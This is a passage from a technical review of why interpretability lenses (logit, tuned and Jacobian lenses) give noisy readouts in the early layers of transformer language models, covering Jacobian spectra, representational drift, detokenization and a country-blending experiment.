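Multiplying each block's output by 1/√L fixes this. The factor per block drops from 2 to 1 + 1/L, so the combined factor for L blocks stays below e, about 2.7. Pre-normalization without this scaling only slows the collapse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) traces the collapse to the large gap between the attention matrix's largest eigenvalue and the rest, and finds that it happens across long contexts as well as many layers. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) disputes how general the problem is, because in its theory dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, is enough to prevent it.

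Rank collapse is a poor explanation for noisy early readouts in trained models. It gets worse with depth, so it should harm readouts from late layers most, but lenses work best there. Noci and colleagues proved that under full collapse, the weights that determine where the model attends receive no gradient. A model in that state could not learn where to attend, so a model that attends sensibly has either avoided full collapse or escaped it.

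### Pre-normalization and late layers that do little

Pre-normalization affects the Jacobian in another way. Every block adds to the residual stream, so the stream gets longer with depth, and the derivative of normalization gets smaller. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, turn this into a bound on the largest singular value of the whole product:

largest singular value ≤ product over layers of (1 + A/σ_k + B/σ_k²)

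A and B are constants, and σ_k is the standard deviation of the residual stream's entries at layer k. If σ_k² grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so fast that the product stays below a fixed limit however deep the model is. Late layers then barely change what passes through them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the bound grows linearly with depth if σ_k² grows linearly, but the product as written grows faster in that case, roughly as e^(2A√L). The derivation also assumes independent Gaussian weights and activations, and an upper bound on the largest singular value doesn't prevent the smallest ones from going to zero.

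Measurements on trained models support the main idea. Sun and colleagues plotted the Jacobians of blocks in Meta's LLaMA2-7B and found them close to diagonal in the deep layers. They also removed single layers from several pre-normalized models, and removing one beyond about the 18th layer reduced accuracy only slightly on a broad knowledge test. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes after each block, removing late layers hurt performance most.

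The evidence that deep models underuse their layers is stronger than the evidence for why they do. Sun and colleagues propose dividing each normalization's output by the square root of the layer number, and they report better training results for models of up to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this scaling did not clearly improve the use of late layers and instead moved computation earlier. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) measured how far each layer's Jacobian is from the identity in models built to differ in depth, and also found that deeper models use their layers less well.

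The number of layers left is therefore a misleading measure of a lens's distance from the output. A lens that starts at 70 percent of depth has to account for layers that mostly pass the hidden state along, while one that starts at 10 percent also has to account for the layers that change it most.

### Growth rates per layer

Dynamical systems theory has a standard unit for this kind of growth. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent of a direction is the logarithm of its singular value s_i, divided by the number of layers T:

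χ_i = (1/T) log s_i

This χ_i is unrelated to Pennington's χ. In the worked example, the exponents are 0.049 and −0.051. Classical Lyapunov exponents are limits over infinite time, but a transformer has finitely many layers, each with different weights. A finite-time exponent is therefore an average over one stretch of layers and may differ over another.

Ostrow and colleagues use these exponents to analyze the J-lens. Their simplest model gives each direction one growth rate χ across layers and another, μ, across token positions, so that an effect τ positions later and T layers higher has size

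e^(T χ + τ μ)

Starting from an early layer makes T large, which gives growing directions a greater advantage. But a direction that fades by 2 percent per token has only 13 percent of its strength left after 100 tokens, so J gives more weight to effects that both grow and last. Treating the growth and fading rates as independent is a simplification.

In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues started from a layer halfway through and found that the leading directions of J had larger effects on the output than random directions. The directions along which the hidden states vary most, which they found without using a Jacobian, also had larger effects than random directions. In Qwen3-14B, the effects of these directions matched those of the J-lens directions from about the fifth onward. A large effect on the output is therefore not unique to J-lens directions.

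### Measured layers of trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts give the most complete measurements of trained models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026). They computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They also measured Olmo before training, which shows how much of the result comes from the architecture.

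In Llama, the condition number of a single layer is about a million in layers 0 to 4, between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and 100,000 to a million in later layers. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, so one nearly deleted direction out of 4,096 is enough to make it huge, without any direction growing a millionfold. The largest singular value stays fairly steady from the middle layers on, while the smallest drops sharply at both ends of the model.

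Rotation decreases steadily with depth. Fernando and Guitchounts measure it by calculating the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most and the 64 output directions in which the results appear. The overlap is 1 if the layer only stretches and about 0.016 if the two sets are unrelated. In Llama, it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Early layers therefore move a change into different directions, whereas late layers mostly stretch or shrink it along the directions it already has.

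| Model | Overlap, early layers | Overlap, middle layers | Overlap, late layers | Effective rank of all layers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 326 |
| Olmo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

("Early" in this table covers the first 16 to 19 percent of depth, and "late" a little over the last third.)

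Untrained Olmo mostly passes changes straight through after its first few layers, so training produces much of the rotation. The paper also finds that about 98 percent of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which describe rotation within a plane. This is weaker evidence, because the share would be about 99 percent in a matrix of random Gaussian numbers of the same size, so the count alone doesn't show an effect of training.

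### Whether directions stay aligned

The worked example holds only if each layer stretches the same directions as the previous one. Fernando and Guitchounts tested this by comparing the 64 leading output directions of each layer with the 64 leading input directions of the next. The overlap was at chance in Llama, below chance in Gemma and twice chance in trained Olmo. On this evidence, the example's picture of two directions that keep their gains through 60 layers is wrong for these models.

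Aubry, Meng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024). The leading directions of different layers line up in more than 30 trained models, most strongly between neighboring layers, but not in untrained models. However, the study compared the layers' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other, and left out the identity part of each Jacobian. Both results can be true if many layers share an input direction v and an output direction u, with u and v unrelated.

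Growth is then additive. Suppose that each of 60 layers reads a change along v and adds 5 percent of it along u, at right angles to v. The first layer's addition lies along u, where the second layer does not read. The original change is still there along v, because the skip connection preserves it, so the second layer adds another 5 percent. The total is

(I + 0.05 u vᵀ)^60 = I + 3 u vᵀ

The largest singular value of this matrix is 3.3 and the smallest is 0.30, a ratio of 11 instead of 405. All its eigenvalues are exactly 1, so someone who looked only at them would expect no growth. Mathematicians call such matrices non-normal.

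Alignment between layers matters more in some models than in others. Fernando and Guitchounts gave every layer a new random orientation while keeping its internal structure, then multiplied the layers together again. In Olmo, the number of strong directions rose from about 56 to 305, close to what they got by replacing that structure with random numbers. In Llama, it rose only from 7 to 16.5. This fits the overlap measurements, in which only Olmo's neighboring layers were more aligned than chance would predict.

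### From one layer to the whole stack

Effective rank measures how many directions carry the output of a matrix. Divide each squared singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares p_i, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. For Llama, Fernando and Guitchounts found an effective rank of 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together, out of 4,096 dimensions. It fell most steeply at the earliest layers. For Gemma, the effective rank for 42 layers together was 5.9 out of 2,560.

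The comparison with untrained Olmo suggests that training causes most of this concentration. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the drop for the full stack as two orders of magnitude, but 326 to 42 is a factor of about eight. The true factor may well be larger, because they saved computation by keeping only the 512 largest singular values when multiplying layers, which capped the untrained figure at 512. The same cutoff applies to Llama's 436.

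Two simplifications matter more. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on one token at a time, so every attention head could attend only to that token, with a fixed weight of 1. Their Jacobians therefore leave out changes in attention weights and all movement of information between positions. They also averaged each layer's Jacobians over the 1,000 passages before multiplying them across layers, so the product is not the network's Jacobian on any actual text.

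Ostrow and colleagues avoided both simplifications, but they measured only from the middle of the model. They computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models, using texts ranging from poems to contract clauses, and recorded the effect on the final hidden state one token later. The 100 largest singular values roughly followed a power law, where going twice as far down the list always divides the value by the same factor, so no point separates the strong directions from the weak ones.

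A third method freezes every nonlinear part of the model at its value for a given text, which reduces the computation for that text to one matrix. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a few singular vectors were enough to approximate the result in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. The matrix describes what the model computes from its input but not how the output would respond to a change, so it supports the other results only indirectly.

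Jaca and colleagues followed actual changes instead of derivatives. They nudged one token's embedding and measured the size of the resulting difference at each layer. The difference grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last few. A second model, with 3.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In the middle layers, the difference was almost exactly proportional to the nudge (the fitted exponent was 0.993, where 1 is perfect proportion), so the product of Jacobians accurately describes very small changes.

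Normalization may be responsible for the early growth. Aubry and colleagues found that hidden states in most trained models get longer roughly exponentially with depth, so early ones are short. Normalization divides by this small length, which magnifies any change. The MLP blocks alone probably do not explain the growth, because they did not amplify the average change in the first few layers.

If trained models stretch and squeeze small changes mostly in the first few layers, the spectrum explains noise at 5 percent of depth better than noise at 30 percent. In Llama, the strongest rotation and the first set of extreme condition numbers end at about 16 percent of depth, while the J-lens in Sonnet 4.5 stays noisy until 38 percent. The comparison is loose because these are different models.

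### Large gain through few directions

It may seem odd that a stack of layers can amplify changes overall and still let only a handful of directions dominate. The two go together. Imagine a Jacobian with 4,096 singular values, seven of them equal to 100 and the rest equal to 1. The mean squared singular value is

(7 × 100² + 4,089 × 1²) / 4,096 ≈ 18

so a change in a random direction becomes about four times as long. Nearly 95 percent of its squared length now lies in seven directions, although it began with only a tiny part there. The total gain is large because of those seven directions, and for the same reason the output looks seven-dimensional.

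In trained models, both effects have a common source. Fernando and Guitchounts split each layer's Jacobian into its eigenvalues and the non-normal remainder, the part that moves a change from one direction to another. When they deleted the remainder, the effective rank of the full stack rose from 7.1 to 45 in Llama, from 56 to 314 in Olmo and from 5.9 to 39 in Gemma. The total gain fell by several orders of magnitude. When they instead replaced Llama's remainder with random numbers of the same overall size, the effective rank rose to 216. The concentration therefore depends on how training arranged the remainder, not just on how large it is.

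The imaginary Jacobian has an effective rank of only about 12, yet 4,089 directions pass through it at full strength. Llama's effective rank of 6.7 means that about seven directions account for most of the output's response. The others could be almost entirely suppressed, or they could pass through unchanged while a few directions are greatly amplified. The effective rank therefore can't establish Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that only about seven of Llama's input directions survive from end to end.

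### Faint directions can still be readable

A wide spectrum does explain one feature of early J-lenses. Ostrow and colleagues write the J-lens direction of a token q in terms of the singular values σ_i of J, its input directions v_i and its output directions u_i:

direction of q = Σ σ_i ⟨u_i, w_q⟩ v_i

Here w_q is the token's row of the unembedding. If a few σ_i are far larger than the rest, almost every token's direction is a mixture of the same few v_i, so the directions fall into a small subspace, as they do below 38 percent depth in Sonnet 4.5. However, J is an average over texts, so its directions may not be narrow even if those in one text's Jacobian are.

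Even a very uneven J does not have to produce junk. Apart from the shared normalization factor, the score of token q is

Σ σ_i ⟨u_i, w_q⟩ ⟨v_i, h⟩

so the gain σ_i is only one of three numbers that matter. The last one says how much of the hidden state lies along v_i. With the 60-layer gains from the worked example, a component of 500 along the weak direction would contribute 23, more than the 18.7 from a component of 1 along the strong one. Gain does not reveal how large these components are. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions J amplifies most can account for almost all of the variation in the hidden states or almost none of it.

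The middle number measures how strongly the output direction u_i favors token q. If a strong direction raises all tokens by about the same amount, it has no effect on their order, and a weaker direction determines the ranking. Overall scale doesn't matter either, because normalization removes it. If no singular value of J is exactly zero, J can be inverted, so a probe or another lens could in principle recover whatever J has shrunk.

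A layer with a few dominant directions can still produce a sensible list of words. The strongest evidence comes from the middle layers. The power-law spectra that Ostrow and colleagues measured start halfway through each model, which is within the range where J-lens readouts make sense in several open models and in Sonnet 4.5. The dominant directions may even make the list cleaner if they carry the concept the model is working with. An uneven spectrum can turn a readout into noise only if the dominant directions also have little to do with what the text is about.

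## First view: early layers use different coordinates

A readout can fail even when J stretches all directions equally. An early hidden state may already encode "Mars", but in a direction that the unembedding assigns to another word. If so, a lens that used the right directions could read it.

### A correct state read as the wrong word

In a hypothetical model, the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary is four planets. The unembedding rows are (1, 0) for Mars, (0, 1) for Venus, (−1, 0) for Saturn and (0, −1) for Earth. An early layer stores each planet as its row rotated a quarter turn counterclockwise.

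| Planet | Early hidden state | Logit lens reads | After mapping (x, y) to (y, −x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | (0, 1) | Venus | Mars |
| Venus | (−1, 0) | Saturn | Venus |
| Saturn | (0, −1) | Earth | Saturn |
| Earth | (1, 0) | Mars | Earth |

Each planet still has its own state, so no information is missing, yet the logit lens is wrong every time. Multiplying each state by the same fixed matrix corrects all four readings. The model's later layers have to make the same correction by adding a vector to each state. For Mars they add (1, −1), which turns (0, 1) into (1, 0). The other planets need different vectors, and the four vectors average to zero, so adding one constant vector to every state would not help.

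A shift adds the same vector to every state. Suppose the planets lie along their proper rows, but (0, 5) is added to each state. Mars becomes (1, 5), and the logit lens decodes all four planets as Venus. Subtracting (0, 5) fixes this without a matrix. In the tuned lens's formula, A h + b, the b term alone can correct a shift, while correcting a rotation requires A.

### Representational drift

Belrose and colleagues began their argument for representational drift with the logit lens's failures on models released after GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32, even in a version that kept the model's last layer in place. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

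The logit lens also favored certain tokens regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's average output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times the size of the first.

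A shift alone could cause that bias, but covariance matrices also give evidence that directions change. These matrices record the directions along which hidden states vary. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. After Belrose and colleagues removed them, the covariance matrices of two layers were steadily less similar the farther apart the layers were. The final layer's covariance often differed sharply from those of the layers just before it.

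The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family tested, meaning that it gave more probability to the token that actually comes next. A map trained for one layer also worked on nearby layers with a modest loss. The loss was larger between layers with less similar covariances (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78).

None of this shows that a particular feature moved. A layer can change the covariance by writing new information along unused directions, without moving the old content. The lower perplexity comes from A and b together, so some or all of the improvement could come from correcting a shift.

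### What the final normalization does to an early state

The growth of hidden states with depth can't scramble a logit-lens list by itself, because normalization removes overall scale. It matters once a lens adds a vector. With A = I, and w_q as the unembedding row for token q, the score is (apart from the shared factor)

⟨w_q, Γh⟩ + ⟨w_q, Γb⟩

If later layers add vectors that average ten times the length of h and point in mostly the same direction, b must also be about ten times as long as h. The ranking then depends mostly on b, which is the same for every text.

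The gains Γ cause a different problem because training fits them to final hidden states. Suppose one coordinate is typically 100 at the end of the model and another is typically 1. Gains of 0.01 and 1 would give them equal influence. But an early state with the value 1 in both coordinates would become 0.01 and 1, so the lens nearly removes the first coordinate. A matrix that multiplies that coordinate by 100 would fix this without any rotation.

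Outlier dimensions, the few coordinates with abnormally large values, make this worse. Researchers call these values massive activations when they occur at only a few tokens. Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 200 and the rest about 1 in size, and the unembedding's entries are all of similar size. That one coordinate then produces about 91 percent of the variation in token scores. A final gain of 0.05 on that coordinate would reduce its share to about 2 percent. But if the large value is in a different coordinate at an early layer, the final gains don't suppress it, and every text gets a similar list of top tokens.

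Hidden states and token vectors are also anisotropic, meaning that they cluster around a few directions instead of spreading out evenly. One of these directions reflects how often each token occurs in ordinary text. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a vector d for which softmax(W_U d) matches these frequencies well in every Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia model they examined, from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. A state with too much of d will favor "the" and commas, and one with too little will favor rare tokens, so a shift along this one direction is enough to make a readout look like generic filler or junk.

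### Reading a token and predicting it

Researchers can compare coordinates directly at the start of the model, because the hidden state there is the token's input vector. Some models use the same matrix for input vectors and unembedding rows, which is called weight tying, while others learn two separate matrices. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compares the two matrices in an untied version of OLMo-1B. The average cosine similarity between a token's input vector and its unembedding row was 0.012. It rose to 0.440 after the best rotation and 0.574 after the best linear map.

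Fitting a linear map would improve the match even between unrelated matrices. With about 50,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, random matrices would reach roughly 0.2. So part of the mismatch is a difference of coordinates, which a linear map can undo. Much of the rest may come from a difference in the information the two matrices need to hold, since an input vector represents a word the model has just read and an unembedding row represents a word it might produce next.

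Tied models are a useful test because their two sets of coordinates start out the same. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B, a tied model. In the paper's worked example, the readout from layers 0 to 6, up to about 23 percent of depth, was mostly the token the model had just read. At the word "of", the readout was first "of", then code fragments such as "ReusableCell" and "BoxDecoration", and from layer 21 plausible next words such as "various" and "its". Across 1,000 passages, the readout changed from the current token to the next token at around layer 17, or 65 percent of depth.

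In this model, the logit lens therefore decodes the early layers to the input, and the noise appears in the layers after them. Tying the embeddings does not guarantee this result, since GPT-Neo-2.7B also ties them and the logit lens fails in most of its layers.

Tying the input and output embeddings also doesn't make the model's prediction easier to read in early layers. Lopardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for a tied and an untied OLMo-1B for the same number of steps. At the input layer, the tied model's lens was 9.2 bits from the final output, compared with 7.0 bits for the untied model's. They attribute this to the output side dominating the shared matrix early in training, which leaves the first layers with input vectors that suit them poorly. The two models also learned from different versions of a dataset, so tying may not explain the whole gap.

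### Early content that the logit lens misses

Images provide the best evidence that a linear map can recover content the logit lens misses in early layers. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill et al., 2026) connected a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter language model without vision, and trained only a small adapter between the two. On photographs of dogs on grass, the paper checked whether "dog" or "grass" scored higher at each image patch.

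With the logit lens, "dog" became the top readout on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. With a J-lens, it was the top readout there from layer 12 of 78 (about 15 percent of depth), while the grass patches still read as "grass". The information was certainly present by then, because a linear probe on the adapter's output, before the language model's first layer, already separated object from background with a score of 0.96 (chance is 0.5). All 78 layers together raised this score by at most 0.03.

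The model also responds to these directions. Lee and colleagues added the J-lens direction for "cat" to the dog patches, and "cat" overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. Adding the unembedding row for "cat" at the same strength changed at most one trial. So at the layers they tested, the direction that works for "cat" differs from the one the unembedding uses.

This case favors the view in three ways. Choosing between two words is much easier than ranking the right word first in a whole vocabulary. Lee and colleagues averaged their J over 23 images, so it suits images better than a general-purpose J would. And the vision encoder had recognized the dog before the language model began, whereas a text model has to compute "Mars" in its own layers. The result also did not hold for three smaller Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Their J-lens readouts were weak and steering changed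 at most one answer in 12, even though these models answered correctly.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer text model whose internal units behave like on-off detectors. A tuned lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. On the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the logit lens showed the model promoting "worst" only from layer 9. The tuned lens showed an MLP unit promoting "worst" at layer 3 and another promoting "opposite" at layer 5.

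That six-layer head start comes partly from how Oskin made the comparison. Oskin applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt, but applied the tuned lens at whichever position looked most relevant. The tuned lens's output may also be a guess at a likely answer, as it seems to be in Sonnet 4.5.

The results for individual units suggest that rotation explains only some of the failures. Using the logit lens alone, 38.7 percent of the MLP detectors could be named. Using either lens, the figure was 65.3 percent (two chances would raise it somewhat in any case), which left about 35 percent unnamed. Oskin found that units in the same layer write in different coordinates, so a map that helps most of them can garble others that were readable before. Real layers may therefore lack the single rotation used in the planets example.

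### What a trained map should find

If rotation were the whole problem, training a lens would solve it. The affine map that best predicts the final vector from h, in the sense of least squares, has the matrix

A = Cov(h_final, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov stands for covariance. Yan and colleagues point out that a least-squares fit of this kind assumes neither a bell-curve distribution nor a smooth function. If the later layers only rotate the state, so that h_final = R h, the formula gives A = R and the fit is perfect. Since h_final is also h plus the sum u of all later updates, the same matrix can be written as

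A = I + Cov(u, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

So A stays at the identity only when h has no linear relationship with what the later layers add, in which case b is the average of u. The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence instead of squared error, but it could also reach zero loss by learning R.

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, however, A stays close to the identity. Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the tuned lens and the logit lens assign to the same token. In these layers, the directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, or an angle of about 26 degrees. For the planets, the similarity would be 0, or an angle of 90 degrees.

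The J-lens directions were nearly orthogonal to those of the other two lenses, which Gurnee and colleagues attributed to the J-lens directions being confined to a small subspace at these depths. All three lenses gave different readouts. If early layers used a single different coordinate system, and the tuned lens and the J-lens had both found it, their readouts should have agreed.

One defense of the view against this result is that the training may have stopped too soon. Belrose and colleagues start A at the identity, use weight decay to discourage large weights, and train for 250 steps, or about 65 million tokens. If Gurnee and colleagues trained their lens in a similar way, A could have stayed near the identity even though a better matrix existed. Training the early lenses for longer, from a random rotation, would test this.

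The other, stronger defense is that the tuned lens learns only what helps predict the next token. If an early state held "Mars" in rotated coordinates, but "Mars" did little to narrow down the next word, training would not push the lens to learn the rotation. Gurnee and colleagues saw this effect in their tests for intermediate concepts. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry, where the token after the readout position was a period or a line break. An A close to the identity is therefore much stronger evidence against rotated predictions than against rotated concepts.

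The coordinate view fits slightly later layers of Sonnet 4.5 well, between about 38 and 58 percent of depth. Over this range, the cosine similarity between J-lens and logit-lens directions climbs from near 0 to about 0.7, but their top tokens still rarely agree. This is where the J-lens most often finds concepts that the logit lens misses. On a mental arithmetic prompt, for example, it gives "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers than those where both lenses find the intermediate numbers. Different coordinates therefore probably explain why the logit lens fails in this range, but these layers come after the first third of the model, where the J-lens fails too.

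### Whether the early tuned lens ignores the text

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the early tuned lens is "ignoring the input". Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. Using tuned lenses on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, they found that early readouts consist mainly of very common tokens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent in more than 75 percent of cases, compared with about a third for the final output. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues argue that the model has little context at that point, so it relies on word frequencies.

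A learned b could produce the same pattern. The tuned lens paper reports two tests meant to rule out a bias in the lens. One averaged the probability of each token over many texts. The tuned lens's averages matched those of the final layer, so it was not giving common tokens too much probability overall. But a lens that ignored the text could also pass this test. Of all the lenses that return the same probabilities for every text, the one with the lowest average KL divergence returns the model's average output, which would match perfectly. Liu and colleagues' direction d shows that a single vector can produce probabilities close to ordinary word frequencies, so b could do the same.

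In the other test, Gupta and colleagues cut the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens. "The" still ranked second among the top tokens in early layers. This is better evidence, because if b could set each token's score separately, training would have pushed "the" far down. But b can't do that, since it has only as many entries as the residual stream, far fewer than there are tokens. If training moves b along d to raise commas, "of" and "and", it also raises "the". Reducing the weight of all common tokens together would be a stricter test.

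They also argue that the same loss trains the lens at every layer, yet common tokens dominate only early on. That is true, but each layer has its own b. When a linear map can extract little from the hidden state, the best b supplies word frequencies. When the map can extract more, the lens relies on the state instead. In the same models, the logit lens's early top tokens were mostly rare ones, so the common guesses appear only after training adds A and b.

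Gupta and colleagues also checked the lens without relying on its readouts, by copying hidden states from a sentiment task into a multiple-choice task. The depth at which the copied state began to determine the answer agreed with the tuned lens for three of the four models, but not for Llama3-8B. This supports the tuned lens around the middle of the network, where this change happens, but provides little evidence about the first few layers.

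The evidence from Sonnet 4.5 also doesn't show that the lens's output is independent of the input. In the planets example with a shift, the whole improvement comes from b, much as in Sonnet 4.5's early layers, yet the repaired lens outputs the right planet every time. The sum h + b still includes the hidden state h, and whether h affects the top token depends on its direction and its size relative to b.

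In smaller models, the hidden state clearly has some effect on the tuned lens's early predictions. About 10 percent of the early top tokens that Gupta and colleagues recorded came from outside the 1,000 most frequent, which a constant list could not produce. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that in a 12-layer model, the tuned lens's top token was correct 3.5 percent of the time on the input vectors, 9.0 percent after one layer and 11.7 percent after four. The logit lens scored 3.0 percent after one layer and 5.0 percent after four. A lens that always gave the same token could score no higher than that token's share of the text, and even "the" makes up only 4 to 5 percent of Wikipedia.

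The two groups therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both sets of results are consistent with an early state from which a linear map can recover only a little about the next token, with word frequencies filling in the rest. The groups differ over whether those frequencies come from the model or from the lens, and the tests on the open models can't settle that because none of them removed b. Replacing each hidden state with one from an unrelated text would show how much of the readout depends on the state. The models themselves may also differ, since Sonnet 4.5 could hold less readable information about its output in its first third than a small model does.

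The small models reveal only a little at early layers. In one easy case from *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" is already the top prediction after "Abraham" at the first layer. A fixed map can learn that pairing from the current token alone, even if the model has not yet computed the prediction itself.

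## Second view: early layers do not yet hold word-like concepts

At the last word of "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", the hidden state starts out as the input vector for "is" and contains nothing about planets. Attention has to bring in "planet", "fourth" and "Sun" from earlier positions, and some layer has to turn them into "Mars". According to the second view, most of the first third of the model does this preparation, so the hidden states there do not yet hold word-like concepts for a lens to decode.

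### What early layers do

Tokenizers often split a word into pieces, and the model has to join them before it can use the word's meaning, a step called detokenization. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes that all transformer language models work in four stages, of which detokenization is the first. In the models it examined, early attention heads attend more to nearby tokens than later heads do, and without the first layer, the rest of the network cannot take the immediate context into account. The stages overlap, and they describe averages, so individual tokens may not follow them.

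Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, joins pieces of words. They took words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "poor", and fed them to the model in two pieces, "po" and "or". If the model joins the pieces, the hidden state at "or" should be close to the hidden state for the whole word. Near the end of the model, the cosine similarity between these hidden states was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

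Busigin and Pinter then copied parts of the computation from successful runs into failed ones. For pairs like "poor" and "error", which share their second piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 (counting from 0) closed 53 percent of the gap to the successful word. For pairs like "folder" and "food", which share their first piece, copying that attention output closed only 1 percent, while copying the layer's MLP output closed 53 percent. So attention carries a signal from the first piece to the second, and the MLP combines the two. Copying the whole hidden state at the last piece closed 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6, 19 percent of the way through the model, for six-piece words.

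All 12 models they tested join words in these two steps, within the first 6 to 30 percent of layers. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to relative positions, need one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, need five to ten. Busigin and Pinter suspect that these models must first identify the token just before each one, but have not tested this.

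The process of joining words therefore explains noise at 5 percent of depth better than at 30 percent. GPT-2 doesn't fit the explanation well either. Models with its type of position encoding join words the slowest, yet the logit lens already gives some information about GPT-2's output at the first layer.

Syntax could explain some of the remaining layers. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) sorts tokens by a geometric property of their hidden states. In early layers, this property correlates at up to 0.8 with whether a token is a function word, such as "the", or a content word. The correlation weakens in deeper layers, where there are hints that tokens divide by meaning instead. The pattern appears in GPT-2, Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and in BERT, which reads text in both directions.

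In ordinary text, nobody has a complete list of the hidden variables a model should compute. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on an artificial language whose grammar is fully known. Early in training, the models use only their initial layers and rely on which two or three tokens tend to occur together. As training continues, the middle of the network comes to hold information about the deepest levels of the grammar, and the second half refines the prediction. This supports the idea that abstract content takes several layers to build, although grammar rules are a different kind of content from word-like concepts such as "Mars".

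The best argument for the view comes from earlier studies, cited by Gupta and colleagues, that located a model's factual knowledge in its middle MLP layers. If the fact that Mars is the fourth planet is stored there, it can't enter the residual stream any earlier, and no linear map could read it from the first few layers. But "middle" is too vague to predict a boundary at 38 percent.

### Blending two countries

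Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at that boundary with an experiment on ambiguous input. They used 16 pairs of countries whose names are single tokens, and 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In place of the country's input vector, they inserted a blend of two:

input = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the input vectors of the two countries. The model receives country B at α = 0, country A at α = 1, and an equal mixture at α = 0.5. For each sentence and country pair, they varied α from 0 to 1 and recorded the hidden state at the blended position in every sampled layer.

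To see which country a hidden state was closer to, they drew a line from the hidden state for pure B to the one for pure A in the same sentence and layer. The projection share is how far along this line the blended state lies:

share(α) = ⟨h(α) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

The share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. It depends only on the model's hidden states, not on a Jacobian, unembedding or vocabulary, so a faulty J-lens cannot affect it. This makes it better evidence for a boundary than the J-lens statistics.

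In early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, it stayed near 0 or 1, switching sharply at a threshold value of α. The later layers therefore represent a blended input as one country or the other.

The change was less sudden than this comparison suggests. Gurnee and colleagues also measured the width of the transition, which is how much α had to change for the share to go from 0.1 to 0.9. A proportional response would have a width of 0.8, and an instant switch would have a width near zero. They measured the width for the part of the hidden state along the two countries' J-lens directions and for what remained after they removed the 16 strongest J-lens directions. Both widths fell steeply between about 21 and 42 percent of depth, so much of the sharpening happened in layers where J-lens readouts are still mostly noise.

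An average share of 0.5 could mean that every trial is near 0.5, or that half are near 0 and half near 1. To tell these apart, Gurnee and colleagues looked at individual trials at the most ambiguous blend for each pair. In early layers, most shares were close to 0.5. By about halfway through the model, the shares for the part of the hidden state along the J-lens directions had split into two groups, near 0 and near 1. In the remaining part, many shares were still near 0.5 at that depth and split only by the middle of the workspace layers. So at 38 percent of depth, much of the hidden state may still be close to an even mix when the input is evenly balanced.

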